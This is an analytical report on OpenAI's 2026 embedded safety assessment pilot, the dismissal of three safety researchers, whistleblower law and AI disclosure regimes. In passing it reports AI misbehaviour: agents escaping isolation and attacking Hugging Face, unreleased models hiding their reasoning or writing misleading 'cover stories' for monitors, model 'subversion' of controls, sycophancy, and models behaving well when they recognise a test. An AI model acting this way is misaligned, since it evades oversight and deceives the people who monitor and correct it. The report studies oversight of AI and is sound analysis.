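On 16 November 2026, eleven days after METR published its study of Anthropic, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would send staff to work inside the company. They are METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

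OpenAI wants the four assessors to examine models during training and internal use, so they should see much that customers cannot. It is less clear whether they will learn why OpenAI's executives make the decisions they do.

### Who is assessing what

Apollo described its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

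| Assessor | Question | Time and people | Access | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six staff for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; versions saved during training; training and monitoring records; some researchers | The public, in two reports, after any redactions |
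| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | One training run in the first phase | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes independently, after any redactions or delay |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning; some internal tests; transcripts; safety case documents | OpenAI and the public; a board committee gets the unredacted findings |
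| Goodfire | What is going on inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI fix any problems? | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some findings |

Apollo's work is the most ambitious. It will look for "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls meant to make it or its successors behave as intended. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

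Goodfire differs from the other three assessors because its main readers are the researchers whose training runs it will help debug. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### The protocol

OpenAI's protocol covers six subjects: scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

OpenAI sets the scope according to what it thinks each assessment needs. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR can choose its own priorities, searches and experiments, but only for the one training run.

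Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the assignment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, who called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

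OpenAI had announced that even the first stage would include several models and several versions saved during training, so Apollo had good grounds to expect more than part of one model's training. In Chen's defence, OpenAI had always described the work as having two stages, and access may widen later. Outsiders know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Otherwise, they might have had to wait for a thin report and guess the reasons.

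For on-site work, OpenAI supplies Transluce with devices, computing power and a temporary workspace, and lets it use some of OpenAI's own tools and tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, argues that embedding assessors allows deeper access under stronger security. That is plausible, since sensitive material can stay on the company's machines. But assessors working at OpenAI still do not see everything employees see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor has access to OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss their work with each other.

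If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company, and can then take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This right is useful because a manager who refuses access knows that directors may hear about it. Transluce does not say whether the committee can order OpenAI to change its decision.

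The protocol also covers disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods, which in auditing usually limit how soon someone can move between an auditor and its client. People do move between these organisations. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo and later worked on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot apart from computing costs and equipment. OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, so it has a say in who assesses it. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire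 is still in the unusual and awkward position of assessing a possible buyer.

OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but adds the helpful limit that OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers if the cuts affected their conclusions.

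OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI document under which AI companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Security researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw privately, as a custom, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. A delay makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system, but less sense for a finding that a manager ignored a warning, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

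The tightest restriction is on Transluce, which will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about such models. Its public findings will therefore concern released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Transluce will still add to that testing, because it can read those models' raw reasoning and see OpenAI's private tests. But the public will learn nothing directly about the internal models, which it has no other way to examine.

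### What an assessor can do with something an employee says

Records often show what a company did but not why. An assessor usually has to talk to people to learn the reasons, and OpenAI has strict rules for those conversations.

Apollo's staff can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. But an unapproved employee still can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that fear would make it even harder to approach Apollo when OpenAI has to be told.

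Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose Apollo had been working inside OpenAI under the present rules in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and an approved employee had mentioned that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Apollo would have asked OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agreed, Apollo could have published it, and the evidence would have been stronger than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper because OpenAI could hardly have denied it later. But OpenAI would have chosen what to confirm. It might have attested that the channel existed but declined to attest that executives had read it, or that they had launched the update because users were coming back more often.

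If OpenAI declined, Apollo would have had to find other evidence, which is realistic when the employee's remark is about a model. An assessor who hears that a model cheated during training can look for it in the transcripts. A remark about an executive's motives is much harder to check, because the evidence is mostly in messages, meetings and memories, and Apollo can't read Slack. A second employee with the same story presumably wouldn't be enough, since that would be another conversation with an employee.

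Apollo could then only have reported that OpenAI had declined to attest, and explained how this limited its conclusions. It presumably couldn't have repeated the employee's claim, because then the rule would have no effect. Readers would have known that OpenAI would not confirm something, but not whether the claim was false, commercially sensitive or embarrassing. The New York Times, which had no special access to OpenAI, published the story of the Slack channel based on the accounts of three employees.

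The rule has a reasonable justification. Employees can be wrong about what happened in a meeting they did not attend. Sutskever's memo about Altman relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he had checked very little of it. Staff may also speak more freely if they know that their casual remarks won't appear in a report.

OpenAI does the checking itself. This is less of a problem for technical claims, because Apollo has another way to establish them. But for a claim about why executives chose to go ahead, often only OpenAI could confirm the evidence against itself. A fairer rule might let an assessor publish an account on which several employees agree, marked as unconfirmed and printed beside OpenAI's response, roughly as newspapers already do.

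### How the terms compare with proposed standards

On 18 September, six days after Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what its signatories thought such an arrangement needed to be credible. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many other signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, so they have both experience of such terms and an interest in them.

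| The Forum's condition | OpenAI's terms | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control, and no significant other business with the company | Transluce controls its report and takes no fee; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Largely for Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Four organisations with different tasks | Largely |
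| Openness about methods, access and findings; direct contact with the board; time-limited redactions for critical interests only | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits, and Transluce can go to a board committee, but OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information in general | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce's published terms include none, though it has no fee to lose | No sign of it |
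| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-on-one conversations | Selected material, approved employees and no Slack | No |

The last condition is the most clearly unmet, and Transluce admits this in its announcement, which describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity eight weeks earlier. They can fairly answer that six weeks of limited access is better than none, that they have publicly disclosed the limits, and that they and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. But if evaluators accept less than their own minimum, companies have less reason to offer that minimum.

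GovAI's paper discusses seven questions that a company and an assessor must settle when they design an assessment. On scope, it recommends starting with the monitoring of agents inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of models. OpenAI's pilot covers alignment well and monitoring to some extent. None of the four assignments centres on agents' permissions or security controls, which is surprising so soon after agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face.

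The pilot also falls short on duration. GovAI wants assessments to be continuous, but Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. OpenAI does better on timing, because the assessors will study models during training and internal use instead of arriving just before a release. Information gathering is weak for the reasons Von Arx gives. The terms of engagement are mixed, since Transluce is unpaid and has published its terms, but OpenAI vets its staff. For disclosure, GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months could match that pace, although OpenAI hasn't promised similar reporting afterwards. Transluce's right to approach a board committee addresses escalation well and is probably the best part of the arrangement.

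In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. One of its reasons was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, an outsider learns little from the result, so an assessor also needs to know how the model behaves in training and in everyday work. Apollo's plan for the pilot covers both, and the agreement lets Apollo explain its limits. But by Apollo's own account, the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation even before the argument about scope, and the title of its announcement accurately calls the work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

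### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reasons

Nightingale makes the most direct objection, in a memo that Faisal quotes. It wrote that Apollo was getting less access than OpenAI had announced, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise. It thinks the access is "insufficient to assess the claims" in Apollo's assignment. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that these conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Mowshowitz agrees that the promise is unmet, but is glad that OpenAI has let in credible assessors without being forced to.

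One reason OpenAI has given for its design is that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. OpenAI's explanation is less convincing because the Forum and GovAI had both published detailed proposals two months earlier. But nobody had much practical experience to draw on, and first attempts are usually cautious.

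The other reason is the purpose of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims. Constantin explains that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, and builds its safety cases from such claims. On this view, an assessor starts with a claim and gets whatever is needed to test it. Someone checking whether training rewarded subversion needs the training records but has no obvious need to read everyone's messages.

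With this approach, Apollo can give a definite answer to a specific question in its reports, and confidential material unrelated to that question stays private. But an assessor who only tests claims may miss a problem that no claim covers. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so an assessor who checked only the existing tests could have found them all in order. An employee might have mentioned the gap in an informal conversation.

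OpenAI's position on regulation has made the question more important. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that companies can instead host organisations such as Apollo. That argument is much weaker if Apollo can't get enough access to reach a conclusion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

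### Whether anyone may examine executives' decisions

Apollo, METR and Goodfire are studying models and the systems that monitor them, and Transluce is studying tests. None of the four is assigned to examine executives' decisions.

Of the four assessors, Transluce probably comes closest to examining decision-making, because it can read safety case documents. These should explain why OpenAI considered an activity safe enough, what it assumed and what risk remained. Transluce could compare those reasons with the quality of the tests behind them, and its report might show that OpenAI had relied on a test that could not support its conclusion. But a safety case presents the argument a company settled on, and may leave out an employee's disagreement or an executive's pressure to finish quickly.

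Apollo and METR may also learn something about people from technical records. Monitoring records could show that OpenAI's systems flagged a problem on a certain day, and records of changes to training could show what staff did next. An assessor might reasonably conclude that the company was warned, and when. Finding out who read the warning, and why they responded as they did, would normally require interviews or messages.

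OpenAI's September document goes a little further than the agreements because it includes whether teams followed the conditions in a safety case. An assessor who looked into that would be examining people's conduct, but only whether staff obeyed the conditions, not whether executives had chosen good ones or overruled someone who wanted stricter ones. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to cover companies' training, deployment and oversight practices, which could more easily include those executive decisions.

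OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before its agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Under the present terms, an assessor with suitable access could study what the agents did and check whether today's monitoring would catch them. To publish who approved the restart and what they knew, the assessor would have to persuade OpenAI to widen the scope and find an employee who knew and whom OpenAI would let them interview. The assessor would then have to either obtain an attestation or find the answer in records OpenAI had agreed to share.

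The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, including any about internal models, and its members can question executives themselves. The board may therefore learn much more from the pilot about how OpenAI is run than the public does.

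## Employees who take concerns outside the company

Apollo's assessors may interview only OpenAI employees the company approved. But employees can go to a regulator, journalist or safety researcher without being asked. The public learned about OpenAI's Slack channel on sycophancy because employees talked to reporters.

An employee who takes concerns outside the company may lose their job. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them say the company's complaint was about their contact with outside safety organisations.

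### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement forbade those who signed to mention it. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no criticisms or because they had signed the agreement.

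The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving more, but readers still could not check the accusation.

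In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, led a campaign for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. This would let staff and outsiders see which concerns a policy covered and who would investigate them. OpenAI was the only leading developer that had already published its policy in full.

OpenAI had dismissed researchers for alleged leaking before the similar dispute in 2026. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov but could not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were vulnerable to espionage, and he received a formal warning for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. He said the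 alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 September The Information published an article, evidently based on a leak, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that the technique made the model harder to monitor. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the allegation that they had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

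The three researchers wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and published the letter on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and said the article had damaged their own efforts to persuade AI companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. The table lists the reasons they say they were given. It is based on the letter, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

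| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; METR's technical contact on the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Testing models for misaligned behaviour; part of the same investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
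| Wang | Co-leading the work on safety cases | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not tell Forlini the specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. METR declined to comment.

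Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

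Nobody has published what the three shared. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that he was working with board members and senior executives on commitments between companies. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised it with them. The automatic deletion is consistent with a leak, but many people use it for privacy, and it may have destroyed the evidence that would have cleared them.

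The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was still working them out during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent. METR's work required confidential information, so Korbak must have had permission to share some of it, and whether he broke a rule depends on where that permission ended. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing the policy and saying which part each person broke. It might have good legal or privacy reasons not to, but without those details its account is no easier to check than the researchers'.

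The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside assessors less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four assessors it announced in November. The fear about access looks better founded, because Apollo complained about the scope of its assignment.

### What Congress asked

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissal of three "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. Such a letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could choose how much to say.

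The lawmakers also repeated a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the July attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its technical report or in its August reply to Casar. If the account is accurate, staff had identified a weakness that helps explain the break-in, and executives had given a commercial reason for accepting it.

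### Who the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect certain people who report certain subjects to certain recipients. An employee who doesn't meet all three of these conditions may have no protection.

| Law | Who | Subjects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another such employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
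| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of the law | Government bodies, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A suspected breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Much the same as in New York | Government bodies, supervisors, directors, and supervisors at organisations that have a contract with the employer |
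| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US federal) | Anyone | A trade secret, disclosed in confidence only to report a suspected breach of the law | A government official or a lawyer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US federal) | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a superior |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and serious dangers that a company fails to address | Federal agencies, Congress or a superior |
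| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |

METR is a private organisation, so an employee who tells it something without permission is probably unprotected under almost all of these laws. Illinois's law might cover a disclosure to a supervisor at an evaluator with a contract, though this would be an unusual use of the law. None of the American laws in the table lists journalists as recipients.

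SB 53 would probably count Korbak, Balesni and Wang as covered employees, because they worked on safety. They would have a stronger case over anything they told OpenAI's executives than over anything they told METR. They would first have to show that they had reported a danger serious enough for the law to cover, whereas their public defence is that they were doing their jobs. If they also showed that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, for legitimate reasons. It would then have to produce evidence of the violations it has so far described only in general terms.

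The danger has to be very serious. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A tester's concern about a flattering chatbot would be unlikely to meet that definition. The tester could still use California's general whistleblower law if the company seemed to be breaking another law, but that wouldn't cover the many poor decisions that are legal.

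SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts or policies to prevent protected reports, which would rule out applying the 2024 exit agreements to a safety employee who wanted to contact the attorney general. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and report to directors every quarter. The law lets an OpenAI safety researcher report a serious danger to the attorney general in confidence, but the researcher would need OpenAI's approval to discuss it with Apollo's assessors.

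European law lets more people report and more readily protects those who go public. A worker who reports to an authority and gets no adequate response within a deadline, usually three months, may go public and keep their protection. A worker may go public at once if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. A private conversation with METR fits neither rule, because METR isn't an authority and the information doesn't become public. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous online reporting tool since November 2025. Someone in San Francisco could use it, but they might struggle to enforce European protection against dismissal by an American employer.

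Under most of these laws, information goes to governments. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports by AI employees, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. This protects the people who report, but it also makes readers unlikely to learn which company's executives ignored a warning.

### What staff said about unreleased models

The public learned more from employees who spoke anonymously to a reporter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover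 story" for the people monitoring them.

Customers could not have discovered this, because they cannot use the models. The sources also described a debate that was still under way, whereas a system card normally comes out after such a debate is over. Employees were debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, and others thought training should stop. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff who understood the consequences of a release feared that executives would put profit first.

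OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the debate was taking place. A reporter with anonymous sources can sometimes get a company to confirm an internal decision that it had not announced.

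### The limits of anonymous accounts

The article is still weak evidence about any particular model. Mills does not name the models or give test results, and usually attributes the claims to sources at both companies together, so readers can't tell whether the worst behaviour occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. "Many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the research staff. Some of the sources on the debate about training worked outside the companies. Worried people are also more likely to call a reporter than people who think everything is under control.

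Their motives are hard to judge. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so someone who argues against releasing a model may be risking their own money, which makes the warning more believable. But stories about secret, very powerful models can be good publicity, and this story appeared days after Anthropic sold shares to the public. It is unlikely to be invented, because it has two dozen sources, but they could all be repeating the same few internal rumours.

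Signed statements show how common an opinion is better than anonymous accounts do. NPR reported that in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. But readers can't learn from a signature what the person has seen at work, while an anonymous source can describe a meeting that a named employee would be afraid to mention.

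### The company's interest in confidentiality

OpenAI has secrets to protect. The dismissals came after police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. A company worried about espionage has reason to take unauthorised disclosures seriously even when the employee means well, since a safety researcher's phone may be easier to break into than the company's servers. Executives who expect leaks may also stop inviting safety staff to important meetings, which would leave the people best placed to object less informed.

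These reasons are stronger for some information than for others. A competitor learns nothing about building a model from news that executives were warned about weak monitoring. The article about Astra is a harder case. If a new design makes a model's reasoning difficult to follow, people outside the company have good reason to know, but explaining why the reasoning is difficult to follow may help a rival copy the design. Korbak and colleagues, who worked on this problem, thought that publishing the story had made it harder for companies to reach an agreement.

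An independent organisation that could receive such information in confidence might solve part of the problem. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked for one in 2024, and EU law already lets a company appoint an outside body to run its reporting channel. The organisation could examine a secret design, ask executives about it and publish a warning without the technical details. It would need money the company couldn't withdraw, and employees would need a way to contact it without the company knowing. Korbak and colleagues made a smaller request in their letter, asking OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

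## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has regulated general-purpose AI models since August 2025. None of these laws requires a company to publish its deliberations. The European rules come closest, because a company that signs up to them must explain to a regulator how it decided to go ahead with a model.

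### The four regimes

The three American laws share much of their text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's SB 53, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 315 goes much further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit.

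The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (CSET). The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, spells out these broad duties in detail. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the Act (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

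The table's American columns are based on *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, released or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
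| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each released model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only a regulator gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | The unredacted framework, a full report on each model, and records on request |
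| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Audit | None | None | Every year | None of the whole company, but outside evaluators normally test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
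| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois also make large developers register, name their main owners and pay for running the scheme.

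The maximum penalties differ greatly. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the European Union, but at most $1 million, or about ten minutes' revenue, for a first violation in New York.

### Which duties reach decisions

Under the state laws, a framework must cover ten subjects. Most concern the models themselves, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of unreleased models. But a company must also describe the internal governance that puts its rules into practice, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". A company that doesn't follow its framework risks a penalty.

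These duties make a company's decision rules public and, to some extent, enforceable, but they do much less to disclose the reasons for its decisions. Anthropic's framework did not require it to withhold Mythos, so a company in the same position could follow its framework without ever explaining its choice.

In the United States, a large developer must accompany a release with a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so Anthropic probably triggered this duty when it gave Mythos to partners for cyber defence. The law would then have required some of what Anthropic published on 7 April, but no public report during the previous six weeks, when only Anthropic's staff and outside testers had the model.

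A company that signs the EU's Code promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the time the model goes on sale, the company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for that judgment and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision, and whether governments, evaluators or other outsiders influenced it. No other provision in the four regimes requires an account of a particular decision. Even so, a company could describe the meeting and the committee that approved a release without mentioning that some members had objected.

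Under the Code, companies must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have now, and describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months. One of the Code's examples of information the AI Office may need is that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. That was the worry about OpenAI's Astra in the article that preceded the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. A regulator could therefore learn about such a design without a leak, although the public still might not.

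The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could expose a difference between what a company tells the public and what it believes. Anthropic's public statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research probably would not break the rule, because its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. But an attorney general would need to see that estimate to judge whether the statement was misleading, and outsiders learned of the estimate only from METR.

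Record-keeping duties are weaker in the United States than in Europe. The state laws require a company that redacts a document it must publish to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. They do not require it to keep minutes or memos about a release. Signatories of the European Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code.

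The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's RAISE Act requires each large developer to name three people to receive official inquiries, but it does not specify what they must answer. State attorneys general can subpoena documents under other laws, as Alabama's did after the Hugging Face attack.

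### The Illinois audit

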